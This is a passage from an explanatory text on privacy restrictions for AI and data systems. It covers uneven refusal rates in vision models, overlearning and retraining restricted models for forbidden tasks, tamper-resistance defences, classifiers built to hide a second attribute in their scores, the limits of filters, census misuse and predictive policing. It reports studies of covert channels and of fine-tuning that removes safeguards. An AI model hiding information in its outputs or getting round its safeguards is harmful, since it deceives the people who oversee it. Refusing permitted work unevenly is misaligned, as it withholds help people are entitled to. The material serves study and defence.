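Refusing too often also affects some people more than others. *VISTA* (2026) compared how often six models declined to describe people from five demographic groups. Four almost never declined. Qwen2-VL refused to describe 51 per cent of pictures of Asian people and 35 per cent of pictures of Black people, and Phi-3.5-Vision's refusal rates ranged from 49 per cent for Middle Eastern people to 65 per cent for Asian people. A blind user of either model would get less information about some friends than about others, and the difference would not protect anyone.

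The risk added by describing a person depends mainly on what the user could already see and on how many people the system describes. A sighted stalker with a photograph of a woman learns nothing from being told that she has red hair. The stalker could learn a lot from a guess at which street is behind her, so a developer worried about stalking should prioritize restricting guesses about location over restricting descriptions of appearance. A blind guest at a party who hears what the other guests look like learns roughly what the sighted guests can already see.

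The balance of benefit and risk changes when a system describes everyone who passes a camera and stores the text. A database can hold descriptions of the clothes of 100,000 commuters, far more than anyone could remember, and its owner can search it later for one person. Deleting each description after the user has heard it would prevent that search and preserve nearly all of the benefit to blind users. Training the model to refuse to give names wouldn't prevent it, because the owner can search by description.

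Blind users also want to know who is in front of them, and a ban on naming stops the model from telling them. A service could recognise only friends whose labelled pictures the user has supplied. *Personal Visual Context Learning in Large Multimodal Models* tests models on this kind of task, which GPT-4V's rule against comparing two pictures of a person would have blocked. Relaxing that rule would help a blind man find his sister in a crowded café, but it would also let a stalker supply pictures of a victim and search for her in other people's photographs. The service could reduce this risk by asking friends for consent before storing their pictures and by searching only live images from the user's own camera.

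## What a restricted model still knows and can pass on

A model that refuses to name faces may still recognise them. Models can also learn abilities that nobody intended. A neural network processes a picture in stages called layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the last layer turns the final list into an answer such as "man" or "woman". The lists in between, known as features, can contain far more information than the answer.

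### Abilities nobody trained for

*Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) uses "overlearning" to describe a model that trains on one simple label but forms features from which someone can predict unrelated attributes. The first test copies an arrangement meant to protect privacy. A phone runs the model's first layers and sends only the features to a company's server, so the picture never leaves the phone. An attacker who sees those features also runs labelled pictures through the same layers, then uses the results to train a second model to predict a sensitive attribute from the features alone.

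| What the model learned to predict | What the attacker read from its features | Correct by guessing the most common answer | Correct from the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, from a face | Which of 500 people it was | 1.4% | 33.7% |
| Gender, from a face (another collection) | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% |
| Indoors or outdoors | Type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% |
| A writer's age, from a tweet | Which of 151 people wrote it | 6.9% | 38.5% |
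| The score in a Yelp review | Which of 137 people wrote it | 15.9% | 33.1% |
| Patients' risk of dying | Age group | 16.0% | 32.5% |
| Who is in a picture | Whether two faces came from one photograph | 68.5% | 88.0% |

The networks were small, and the face pictures measured only 50 by 50 pixels. The model in the first row got two out of three identifications wrong, but its training labels contained no names, and guessing would have been right about once in 70 attempts. Correlation doesn't explain the results in the first six rows either, because the attribute had little statistical connection with the label.

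Song and Shmatikov trained four models to predict gender, each on faces of a single race, and then tested them on faces of all four races. An attacker using these models still correctly inferred race 61 to 62 per cent of the time, almost the same rate as with a model trained on all four races.

Varied training data may push a network towards general-purpose features. The early layers of a gender model and an identity model became very similar soon after training began. A gender model trained on pictures of 500 people also moved further from its random starting state than one trained on the same number of pictures of 50 people.

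Developers can try to censor the features. One common method trains the main model alongside a simulated attacker that tries to read the attribute, and penalises the model whenever the attacker succeeds. This cut identification from 33.7 to 30.2 per cent, but a stronger attack on the censored features reached 40.4 per cent. A second method, which also limits the total information in the features, worked better. It cut recognition of scene types from 31.0 to 2.3 per cent, and the model lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on its own task.

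Song and Shmatikov conclude that censoring can't prevent overlearning. Their scene result is an exception, since even their stronger attack reached only 3.1 per cent. Their broader objection is more convincing. Censoring needs a list of attributes to remove and training data in which those attributes vary, so it couldn't have removed race from a model trained on only one race.

### Retraining a model for a forbidden task

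In the second test, someone who has the model itself keeps its trained layers, attaches a new output and trains the result on a small set of examples labelled for the new task. Song and Shmatikov used sets 2 to 10 per cent the size of the original training data. For comparison, they trained models from scratch on the same examples.

Starting from the gender model instead of a new model raised accuracy at identifying people by 7 to 15 percentage points, and starting from the model of writers' ages raised accuracy at identifying a tweet's author by 7 to 13 points. For race, the gain was at most 4.7 points and was close to zero in one of the larger sets. The paper says that retrained models always did better than new ones, but in its own results for the medical records, the retrained model did worse in three of five comparisons and gained less than half a point in the other two.

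The restricted model therefore makes the forbidden system easier to build, especially for someone with few labelled examples. An operator with many examples can build it without the restricted model.

Removing the head start requires censoring the inner layers as well as the last one. When Song and Shmatikov lightly censored the first layer of the gender model, almost all of the head start in identifying people disappeared, and the model's score on gender fell by 1.7 points. Stronger censoring of the same layer lowered the score by 45 points, which left the model useless. They advise regulators to control how people apply models rather than rely on listing what models have learned, which bears on legal proposals to limit the reuse of models.

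### Attempts to block retraining

In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tried to train a model to resist being retrained for a forbidden task. During training, a simulated attacker repeatedly retrains the current model for that task. The procedure then adjusts the model so that this retraining works badly, while keeping it accurate at the permitted task. Ideally, a real attacker would do no better starting from this model than from an untrained network.

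One test used a very small language model and a collection of professional biographies. The permitted task was to recognise a person's profession, and the forbidden one was to recognise their gender. The attacker could try 50 combinations of training settings, and the researchers ran the experiment six times. The blocked model recognised gender about as well as an untrained one did, and it still learned professions easily. Ordinary censoring gave no protection against the same attacker.

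Before the test, Henderson and colleagues had to replace every "he" and "she" with "they". With the original pronouns, an untrained network could learn to recognise gender with over 90 per cent accuracy from ten biographies, so pretraining gave no advantage that blocking could remove. This kind of blocking can't protect an attribute that is easy to learn from scratch. The developer also has to know the forbidden task in advance and collect data on it.

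Later defences have held up poorly when others tested them, which matters most for open-weight models. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *TamperBench* that papers proposing a defence often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps, each a small adjustment of the model's weights. Independent testers have found that the best defences survive several hundred steps.

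Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defences against modification. They applied nine kinds of modification and searched for the most damaging settings of each. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully, specifically and convincingly the model complied. A modification counted only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. All 21 models scored above 0.74 after at least one modification.

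These are worst-case results, so they describe a determined attacker, not a typical user. The tests also used general harmful requests rather than requests to name people in photographs. But a trained refusal to name someone is the same kind of safeguard, and nothing in these results suggests it would last longer.

Leaving the knowledge out of the training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the training data of several models with 6.9 billion weights. Their stricter filter removed about one document in twelve. The models' other abilities didn't suffer, and their knowledge of biological threats stayed low through 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about the subject. That is more than ten times as much retraining as the comparison safeguards withstood.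 Further training on Wikipedia text quickly undid those safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

*TamperBench* doesn't contradict this, because it tested models that had learned to refuse, not models that lacked the knowledge. But O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect a shortage of good data to be a bigger obstacle, since the collection of texts and tests they drew on cost over $200,000 to make. A filtered model can also use the missing information if someone supplies it in the prompt. No combination of defences worked in all their tests.

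Filtering training data suits some privacy restrictions better than others. A model can't reveal a woman's address if the address was never in its training data. But telling faces apart is a skill, and the gender models learned about race from faces of one race, which suggests that such skills can develop without the obvious training data. The data needed for retraining may also be easy to get. A police force with a register of identity photographs already has faces labelled with names, so the cost of retraining might stop an amateur biologist but wouldn't stop the police from retraining a camera system.

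Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends larger safety margins before release, because the original developer can't see what people do with the copies and a repair reaches only those who choose to install it. Tse, Galeev and their colleagues work at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that has released open models. They add that the largest models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and retrain, which concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors. A government that wants to lift a restriction often has both the computing power and the expertise.

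### A permitted score that carries a second answer

An outsider who receives only a model's answers can't read its features or retrain it. *Honest-but-Curious Nets* (Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz, 2021) showed that whether the answers are safe depends partly on who trained the model. The paper considers a company that supplies a classifier, a model that sorts its inputs into categories. The user runs it on a private picture on their own device and sends back only the score. Sharing the score may still be unsafe because the company designed the model that produces it.

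Their simplest example combines two hidden classifiers. Suppose one gives 1 for a smiling face and 0 otherwise, and the other gives 1 for a man and 0 otherwise. The model adds 0.8 times the first answer to 0.2 times the second.

| Smiling | Male | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0.2 |
| Yes | No | 0.8 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 |

A user who treats anything above 0.5 as a smile gets the right answer every time. The company can tell 0 from 0.2 and 0.8 from 1, so it also learns the person's gender.

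Malekzadeh and colleagues then trained standard networks to each do both jobs on photographs of celebrities. The next table compares them with an ordinary smile detector, which was right 92.2 per cent of the time. The last column shows how well a separate classifier trained only on the second attribute performed.

| Second attribute | Read from the ordinary score | Read from the altered score | Altered model's accuracy on smiling | Separate classifier |
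|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male or not | 68.2% | 97.2% | 92.4% | 97.7% |
| Mouth open | 79.6% | 93.4% | 91.8% | 93.4% |
| Heavy make-up | 61.0% | 88.6% | 92.1% | 88.9% |
| Wavy hair | 57.9% | 76.7% | 92.2% | 77.3% |

The altered models revealed the second attribute almost as well as a classifier built for it, and they remained as good at detecting smiles. The ordinary model revealed very little. Its 68.2 per cent accuracy on whether a person was male is roughly what guessing would achieve, because about two-thirds of the people in the training pictures weren't male. Its figure for open mouths is higher only because smiling people tend to open their mouths. Someone who knew only whether each person was smiling could have guessed correctly whether their mouth was open in about 77.5 per cent of the training pictures.

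This limits the worry about overlearning. An honestly trained classifier may have features that reveal race or identity, but its score usually conveys little beyond what the permitted answer implies. The people who run the model are best placed to exploit those features because they can read them directly, while an outsider needs a model that someone deliberately altered.

The scores in the table were raw numbers with no fixed range. Converting them to probabilities between 0 and 1 made the encoding harder but didn't stop it. One altered smile detector that output probabilities still revealed gender correctly 94.2 per cent of the time, and it was right about smiling 91.7 per cent of the time. Models with more output categories can encode more information. An altered classifier that gave raw scores for five age groups revealed which of five racial groups a person belonged to 78 per cent of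 the time, compared with about 49 per cent for an ordinary one. Both got the age group right about 62 per cent of the time.

Checking the model's accuracy wouldn't expose the alteration. Altered models do tend to give less clear-cut scores, but the supplier can reduce this effect by weakening the hidden signal slightly. To find the signal, a tester has to guess which attribute is hidden and needs pictures labelled with that attribute. The signal can also spread to other models. When Malekzadeh and colleagues used unlabelled pictures to train a smaller model to imitate an altered one, the smaller model's scores revealed gender 91.6 per cent of the time, close to the original's 92.7. They built all these classifiers themselves, so the experiments show that a supplier could do this but don't measure how often it happens.

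### How much one answer can carry

A simple bound limits all such encoding. Information theory measures an answer in bits, where one bit is what you learn from a yes-or-no question if both answers were equally likely. If a model gives label *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the average information in its answer is its entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

With *K* possible labels, an answer's entropy is at most log₂ *K* bits, reached when all the labels are equally likely. An answer can't reveal more about a secret than its own entropy, so one answer carries at most log₂ *K* bits about anything. The combined entropy of several answers is at most the sum of their individual entropies, so *n* answers carry at most *n* log₂ *K* bits.

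A yes-or-no label carries at most 1 bit. The four possible scores in the smiling example can carry 2 bits, enough for both attributes. A score from 0 to 1 with two decimal places has 101 possible values and can carry up to 6.7 bits. Singling out one resident in a city of 800,000 takes 19.6 bits, which requires at least 20 yes-or-no labels or three of these two-decimal scores. In theory, a score with unlimited decimal places can carry any number of bits.

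Sending a label instead of a score helps most when the answer to the permitted question takes up all the information the label can carry. Suppose half the people in a set of pictures are smiling and half are male, and the two attributes are unconnected. The same label can be right about both attributes for only half the pictures and about just one for the rest, so the two accuracies can add up to at most 150 per cent. A label that is right about smiling 92 per cent of the time can be right about gender at most 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

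A user who needs only the decision should therefore turn the score into a label on their own device, because rounding it on the supplier's server would still let the supplier see the score.

Repeated answers weaken this protection. A label that is right about gender 58 per cent of the time is a weak clue, but the supplier may receive labels for 101 different pictures of one person. If the errors are independent, a majority vote among those labels will be right about 95 per cent of the time. Asking about the same picture again adds no information if the model always gives the same answer. Limiting the number of answers about each person therefore matters as well as limiting their form.

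The bound measures the number of bits, regardless of how much harm each one can do. One bit is enough to reveal whether someone has HIV. If the permitted label is sensitive, or closely connected with something sensitive, reducing the number of labels to two does not help. A refusal also counts as a label if the model refuses some people and not others.

The bound is too high to be useful for a chatbot. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can convey up to 16.6 bits with each one. Identifying one person among eight billion takes 32.9 bits, so two tokens could be enough in principle. Operators who let a model write freely therefore have to judge what its text means.

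### Why a filter can't always tell what a text conveys

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that no filter can make that judgement reliably in every case. It starts with computer programs, which many chatbots can write. To block every program that behaves in a forbidden way, a filter would need a general method that reads a program and always determines whether its behaviour has a given property. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, rules out any such method.

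Rice's theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real computers and their outputs are finite. But decades of work on detecting computer viruses suggest that the problem is also hard in practice.

Their second argument applies to any finite text. Two sisters can agree that "the weather is lovely" on a postcard will mean that their mother's test was positive, and nobody else who reads the card can tell. Similarly, any permitted text could stand for any forbidden one under some possible agreement. A filter with no information about what the writer and reader have agreed can't rule out that a harmless text carries a forbidden message. If it must never make a mistake, it can only let everything through or block everything.

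The argument assumes that the model can follow whatever agreement the reader proposes. Glukhov and colleagues noted in 2023 that models often made mistakes with such instructions, but this is a smaller obstacle for today's models. A more important limit is that the argument is about certainty and gives no failure rate, while many operators would accept a filter that rarely fails. Mehta's simple filter caught nearly all the email addresses and phone numbers planted in chat summaries. Because none of them were disguised, this is good evidence about accidental leaks but poor evidence about deliberate ones.

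A more recent paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), examines what a filter can do in a realistic amount of computing time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, roughly that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer, it shows that there are significant computational barriers to filtering harmful content in both users' prompts and a model's answers. It concludes that developers can't make a model safe by leaving it unrestricted and relying on a separate filter. This is stronger than an argument about unlimited time, but it too concerns guarantees and doesn't measure how often filters fail in ordinary use.

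An operator can avoid much of the problem by allowing only answers from a fixed list approved in advance. Glukhov and colleagues describe this as a very restrictive exception, because the model can no longer output anything unexpected. The restriction doesn't make a camera that outputs only a crowd count any less useful. A fixed list also makes the capacity bound useful again, since each answer chosen from 16 approved sentences can carry at most 4 bits.

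### Leakage across permitted answers

Approving each answer separately leaves out what a reader can infer from several together. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed measuring what the reader ends up believing. Suppose the forbidden fact is which illness a patient has. If the reader gives the correct illness a probability of *p* before seeing the answers and *q* afterwards, the leakage is

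*q* log₂(*q*/*p*).

If the answers raise the reader's confidence from 10 to 90 per cent, the leakage is 2.85 bits. If they raise it from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent, confidence also increases ninefold, but the leakage is a hundred times smaller because the reader still doesn't believe the conclusion. The measure also deducts what the reader could already guess. Most safety tests count how often a model gives a forbidden answer, so they would record no failure if a reader worked out the illness from permitted answers.

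Glukhov and colleagues then considered a filter that treats every answer separately. If it keeps the expected leakage from any one answer below *ε*, then *k* answers leak at most *kε* plus a term for the dependence between them. That term can be larger than *kε*. For example, the two payroll totals together gave Anna's salary exactly, though neither revealed it alone.

Even without such dependence, a strict limit makes the system much less useful. One defence in the paper gives the real answer with some probability and an empty reply otherwise. If the worst single answer would leak half a bit, and the operator wants 100 answers to leak no more than 1 bit in total, each answer may leak only 0.01 bits on average. The system can then give a real answer only 2 per cent of the time, including to honest users who ask the same questions. Glukhov and colleagues also prove that any defence that meets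 their standard can be very useful only when users' questions have little to do with the forbidden knowledge, or when its answers point users towards harmless conclusions.

This standard is harder to meet than differential privacy, which holds regardless of what the attacker already knows. The operator has to decide in advance which facts are forbidden, make assumptions about what readers already believe, and find the most revealing answer the model could give to any question. That last step may be possible for a table of salaries, but nobody can check every question people might ask a chatbot.

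An operator can instead keep a record of what each user has received. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, found that tracking requests across accounts helps when the service can reliably link those requests to one user. Without that link, tracking can't provide strong protection without many wrongful refusals. A hospital that gives each researcher one account under their real name could keep such a record, but this would be much harder for the operator of a free chatbot with anonymous sign-up.

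## Group-level predictions that harm without identifying anyone

The failures described so far all end with someone learning a fact about a particular person, which can enable individual harms such as blackmail. Group harms don't require facts about particular people, because someone can inflict them on everyone in a category or a place using aggregate outputs alone. For example, an army that wants to clear an ethnic group out of a city only needs to know where the group lives. A restriction can therefore withhold every individual record and still not prevent a group harm.

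### The 1940 US Census

The census law of 1929, quoted in Anderson and Seltzer's *Discussion*, restricted outputs much as today's law does. The Census Bureau could use answers "only for the statistical purposes" for which people gave them. It could publish nothing that identified anyone, and only its sworn employees could see individual forms. The law also forbade using the information "to the detriment of the person or persons" it concerned.

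The FBI wanted access to census records before the United States entered the war. Its director, J. Edgar Hoover, complained that the Census Bureau had repeatedly refused to give information about people under investigation, including a Japanese American. In late 1939 the Justice Department and the military intelligence agencies proposed opening individual records to investigators. The census director, William Austin, led the opposition, and the government dropped the plan. His successor, J.C. Capt, supported opening the records and was working to change the law within days of his appointment in 1941, but his bill stalled in the House of Representatives.

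Individual records were therefore still confidential when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, but tables were not. According to *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001), the Census Bureau published the first of several special releases about people of Japanese ancestry two days after the attack. In January 1942 it gave West Coast military authorities counts for each census tract. It also supplied maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each block. In late February it sent Calvert Dedrick, a senior statistician, to San Francisco to help with the removals.

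The army then divided the coast into 108 areas of roughly 1,000 Japanese Americans each, and posted orders that named no individuals but told everyone of Japanese ancestry there to report for removal. In *The Myth of Census Confidentiality*, Okamura told the federal commission that investigated the internment that the War Department's own report called the census its planners' "most important single source of information prior to the evacuation". The government eventually held about 120,000 people in camps.

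In LAist's *Yes, The Census Bureau Helped Make Japanese American Internment Possible*, Kenneth Prewitt, who ran the Census Bureau from 1998 to 2001, says that the tables revealed nobody's identity but showed which blocks to go to. A minimum group size would have hidden blocks with two or three Japanese American residents but not the blocks with forty, which mattered most to the army. Differential privacy would have protected people little better, since it keeps the totals for large groups roughly right.

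Congress suspended confidentiality only on 27 March 1942, through an amendment in the Second War Powers Act. The amendment, which Capt had arranged for, let the commerce secretary give individual records to any agency that requested them for the war. But Okamura points out that nearly all the planning for the removals took place in late February and early March, when the records were still confidential.

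Whether the tables broke the 1929 law is disputed. Okamura argues that imprisonment was plainly a detriment to the people who had answered the census. Vincent Barabba, the Bureau's director in 1980, replied that the clause was a warning to people who received identifiable records, and that the law didn't bar the use of aggregate statistics against a group. No court has ruled on the question. Okamura's reading fits the wording better, but if Barabba was right, the Bureau followed a law that offered no protection against this harm.

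### The list of names from 1943

In 2007 Seltzer and Anderson found documents showing that the Bureau had released names, which it had denied for decades. According to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked on 4 August 1943 for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The Bureau supplied them within seven days, and its memos bear the initials "JC", which the researchers identified as Capt's.

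The list had 79 names, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans' data*. The Secret Service wanted it to investigate threats against President Roosevelt after a report that a man had talked of killing him, though that man was already in a mental hospital.

The documents don't show that the Bureau supplied names from other parts of the country. Seltzer inferred from the quick reply that this was "a well-established path". That is plausible, but the reply could also have been quick because the list was short. In January 1942, before the suspension, Capt told an advisory committee that if the defence authorities wanted names, he "would give them further means of checking individuals". In July 1942 the army told Dedrick to help find out where certain people of Japanese ancestry were. This shows that Capt was willing and that the army asked for help, but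 not that the Bureau handed over names. It is also unclear whether the Secret Service watched anyone on the list of 79.

Prewitt apologised in 2000 for the Bureau's part in the internment, when officials still believed it had released only tables. The 2007 evidence that it had also released names convinced him. A Bureau spokeswoman, Christa Jones, answered that the disclosure was legal in 1943 and that privacy protections are far stronger now. Those protections mainly concern identifiable records. The tables did far more damage than the 79 names, although releasing the names was the clearer breach of trust.

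Nobody has measured how much the removals depended on the tables. Seltzer and Anderson accept that withholding data may not stop an abuse, but argue that it makes the people responsible less efficient, so fewer people suffer.

### The Arab American tables

In July 2004 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, obtained documents showing that the Census Bureau had made two special tables for the Department of Homeland Security. EPIC's *Freedom of Information Documents on the Census* describes both. The first listed cities with at least 10,000 residents, of whom 1,000 or more reported Arab ancestry. The second, over a thousand pages long, gave counts by zip code for categories such as Egyptian, Iraqi and Lebanese. A rule requiring a minimum group size of 1,000 would have allowed the first table.

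A customs official said by email that the figures would help decide which languages to use on airport signs about declaring currency. El-Badry and Swanson (2007), in *Providing census tabulations to government security agencies in the United States*, doubted this, asking why the department needed figures for zip codes and for cities without airports, and noting that 98 per cent of Arab Americans spoke English fluently. These are good questions, but the documents don't show that the department used the tables for anything else.

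The data were already public. The Bureau's director, Louis Kincannon, said that the official could have made the same tables with American FactFinder, the Bureau's public website, but hadn't managed to. Refusing the request would therefore have done little more than delay the department.

Hermann Habermann, then the Bureau's deputy director, later defended the release in a journal article, arguing that the Bureau had kept its promise of confidentiality and that governments inevitably use statistics in ways that benefit some groups and harm others. Anderson and Seltzer replied that his point about benefit and harm describes the allocation of public money, and that using small-area counts to find an ethnic group turns a statistical system into a surveillance system. They proposed a separate category, "meso data", for tables covering areas small enough that someone could use the data to target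 a vulnerable group.

Habermann explains in *Rejoinder* that the Bureau tried for a time to screen such requests by requiring senior staff to approve any that came from law enforcement or concerned a sensitive population. The Bureau dropped the policy because it had no authority to refuse requests on those grounds and couldn't write defensible criteria. It now publishes the subject of each custom table and who asked for it.

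Prewitt takes a position between the two in *Statistics in the National Interest*. He agrees that a statistical agency can't make group harm a test for releasing data, because almost any useful statistic would fail it. He would still have refused this request, since people who distrust the census stop answering it.

Habermann's point about criteria is the hardest to answer. Whether a table counts as meso data depends partly on what the recipient intends, and the Bureau could learn that only from the recipient. The Bureau could limit geographic detail without judging anyone's motives, but the limit would apply equally to a health department choosing a site for an Arabic-speaking clinic.

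### Forecasting where crime will happen

Police forces use predictions about places much as the army used counts. PredPol, an American company later renamed Geolitica, sold software that marked 500-by-500-foot boxes where it predicted a crime during a coming shift. The software used the type, place and time of past crimes and produced no information about suspects, so the EU's ban on some predictions about individuals wouldn't cover this kind of output.

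The method resembles models of earthquake aftershocks. The expected rate of crime in a box at time *t* is

λ(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *θω* *e*^(−*ω*(*t* − *t*ᵢ)),

where *μ* is the box's usual rate and the sum covers past crimes there, at times *t*ᵢ. Each crime is expected to set off *θ* more, and *ω* determines how quickly that effect fades. Suppose a box usually has 0.01 burglaries a day, *θ* is 0.2 and *ω* is 0.1 per day. A burglary today triples the rate to 0.03, and after a week it has fallen to 0.02. Boxes with a long record of reported crime have a high *μ* and keep being marked even in quiet weeks.

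In *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), the news outlets The Markup and Gizmodo analysed 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 police forces. The predictions fell disproportionately on neighbourhoods with more Black, Latino and low-income residents. A few neighbourhoods received more than 11,000 each, while some whiter and richer ones received almost none. PredPol's maker disputed the data and said that its forecasts used crimes reported by victims. Since nobody has a complete record of crime, the analysis couldn't establish how much of the gap reflected real differences in crime.

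Police records can skew such a model's predictions. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes recorded in Oakland, California. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested the two groups used drugs at similar rates. Drug records depend heavily on where officers look, so the problem is probably smaller for burglaries.

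The Markup then checked how often the forecasts came true. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) covers 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, from 2018. The reporters included only places that officers hadn't patrolled, so a patrol couldn't have prevented the predicted crime. Fewer than 100 predictions, or under 0.5 per cent, matched a reported crime of the predicted type. The match rate was 0.6 per cent for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1 per cent for burglaries.

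These rates can be compared with chance. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or some 670 boxes. If the city had one robbery or aggravated assault a day, a box chosen at random for an eight-hour shift would be right about 0.05 per cent of the time. On that assumption, the software did about twelve times better than chance. It was still wrong 99.4 per cent of the time, and its forecasts could bring extra police attention to the people in the marked boxes.

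Controlled trials give a mixed picture of the benefits:

- George Mohler and colleagues (2015) compared the software with police analysts in Los Angeles and Kent, England. It predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did. In Los Angeles, patrols that followed it reduced crime by an average of 7.4 per cent, while patrols that followed the analysts had no significant effect. Several of the researchers had ties to PredPol.
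- RAND, a research organisation, evaluated a different forecasting model in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2014. It found no statistically significant fall in property crime, but the trial was small and districts applied the model unevenly.
- In Philadelphia, Jerry Ratcliffe and colleagues (2021) tested another product. Marked police cars in the predicted areas were followed by 31 per cent less property crime than expected, but there were too few crimes for the result to be statistically significant. Unmarked cars made no meaningful difference.

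The evidence that concentrated patrols reduce crime is stronger than the evidence that this software improves on an ordinary map of past crimes. Anthony Braga and colleagues (2019) reviewed 78 tests of patrols and other police work at crime hot spots, and 62 reported noteworthy reductions.

Evidence that the forecasts themselves harmed residents is also limited. The Markup and Gizmodo obtained arrest records from 11 cities. Places with many predictions had high arrest rates, but the rates were no higher on days with a prediction than on days without one. In the Los Angeles trial, PredPol co-founder Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues (2018) found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when officers used the software and days when they used analysts' maps. Neither study measured stops that ended without an arrest, which are probably the most common way extra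 patrols affect residents.

### Which harms an aggregate-only rule reduces

| Harm | Information needed | Does releasing only aggregates help? |
|---|---|---|
| Stalking | One person's address or movements | Yes, unless reconstruction is possible |
| Blackmail | A secret linked to a name | Yes, unless reconstruction is possible |
| Refusing one applicant insurance because of an illness | That applicant's diagnosis | Yes, unless the group's figures give it away |
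| Refusing everyone in a postcode | The postcode's average costs | No |
| Extra police stops on certain streets | A forecast for each street | No |
| Removing an ethnic group | Counts for each block | No |

The rule can still make some group harms more expensive. Suppose an insurer wants to avoid customers with a certain illness but knows only the illness rate in each postcode. Where 2 per cent of residents are ill, refusing the whole postcode means losing 49 healthy customers for every ill one. Where 40 per cent are ill, it means losing only 1.5, and the insurer may decide that this is worth it. The rule therefore protects people less when more of their neighbours share the trait.

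That drawback doesn't deter someone who has another way to identify the group's members on arrival. The army didn't need to remove everyone on a block, because its orders applied only to people of Japanese ancestry.

The surest safeguard that Seltzer and Anderson describe is not to collect the trait. After the Second World War, the Netherlands removed religion from its census and population register, which the German occupiers had used to find Jews. But leaving out a trait also removes evidence that a group can use in its own defence. In the United States and Britain, advocates for some vulnerable groups have been among the strongest supporters of detailed questions about ethnicity, because programmes to redress discrimination rely on the answers.

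## How permitted uses widen after deployment

An output restriction can work well when a system starts and fail years later if someone who has the power to widen the permitted uses does so. Critics usually call this function creep. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, noted that hundreds of publications a year used the term to criticise new technology, but nobody had written a paper about the concept itself.

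### What separates function creep from innovation

By Koops's definition, function creep is a change in the "proper activity" of a system that processes data, and the change is both "imperceptibly transformative" and, for that reason, contestable. Suppose a firm installs badge readers to keep strangers out of its building, and a manager later uses the entry times to see who arrives late. The parts of the definition apply to the badge readers as follows:

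- The *proper activity* is what people understand the system to be for, which is usually narrower than what it can do. A hammer can crush a skull, as the reference entry *function creep* points out, but its function is to hit nails. The badge readers recorded times from the first day, but their job was to control a door.
- A change is *transformative* if the system starts doing a different kind of thing. Fitting readers to ten more doors doesn't count, but turning a lock into a time clock does.
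- It happens *imperceptibly* if it looks like a small extension of what went before, so nobody stops to ask whether this is now a different system. The manager doesn't have to hide anything.
- It is *contestable* because the staff have reasons to object and nobody has asked them.

The lack of discussion separates function creep from innovation. Koops explains that people worry both about the change itself and about the failure to acknowledge it as a change that needs debate. If the firm announces its plan and argues it out with the staff, that is an ordinary change of policy, even if some of them still hate it. This makes the definition narrower than everyday usage. Hong Kong's police said in advance that their street cameras would recognise faces, so that change was hardly imperceptible, but announcing it did not make it less intrusive.

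Some kinds of loosening don't change a system's purpose. The legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi describes "safeguard rollbacks" in Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022). In 2013 Sweden let its police and security service direct military signals intelligence towards subjects that interested them, but barred them from receiving reports on matters under criminal investigation. The government later decided this limit was impractical, because the reports would stop just as a suspected plot became serious enough to investigate. In 2019 it replaced the limit with a weaker one on how police could use the information. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) proposes the term "drift" for a system that keeps its official role but increasingly emphasises one side of it.

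In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Arif Kornweitz objects to the word "creep" because it suggests that somebody had the system under control until something went wrong. Kornweitz argues that face recognition and similar systems "are built to be repurposed", so new uses are normal and to be expected. Kornweitz is also sceptical of proposals to program purpose limits into police software, and argues that the belief in control by design allows uses to spread.

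On this view, a possible use can do harm before anyone adopts it. The UN World Food Programme, which holds biometric data on aid recipients, announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data-analysis company with ties to the intelligence sector. Red Crescent workers in Syria then feared that the Assad government might suspect them of supplying data to American agencies and retaliate. The programme said Palantir had no access to the personal data.

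The experiments on overlearning support Kornweitz on the technical point, since training a network only to tell men from women made it easier for its owner to identify individuals. But the argument doesn't hold for every system. Amsterdam's radar sensor can't recognise a face, whatever the city decides. Even where the capability exists, somebody has to decide to use it, and other people can sometimes stop them.

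### The usual sequence and who decides

Permitted uses tend to widen in four stages: the data or capability already exists, a new need arises, someone changes a setting, contract or statute, and the new use becomes routine. Eurodac, the EU's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, went through all four.

1. EU governments created Eurodac in 2000 to work out which country should handle an asylum application, and it began operating in 2003. It could already match a new set of fingerprints against the stored ones, which is also what a detective needs.
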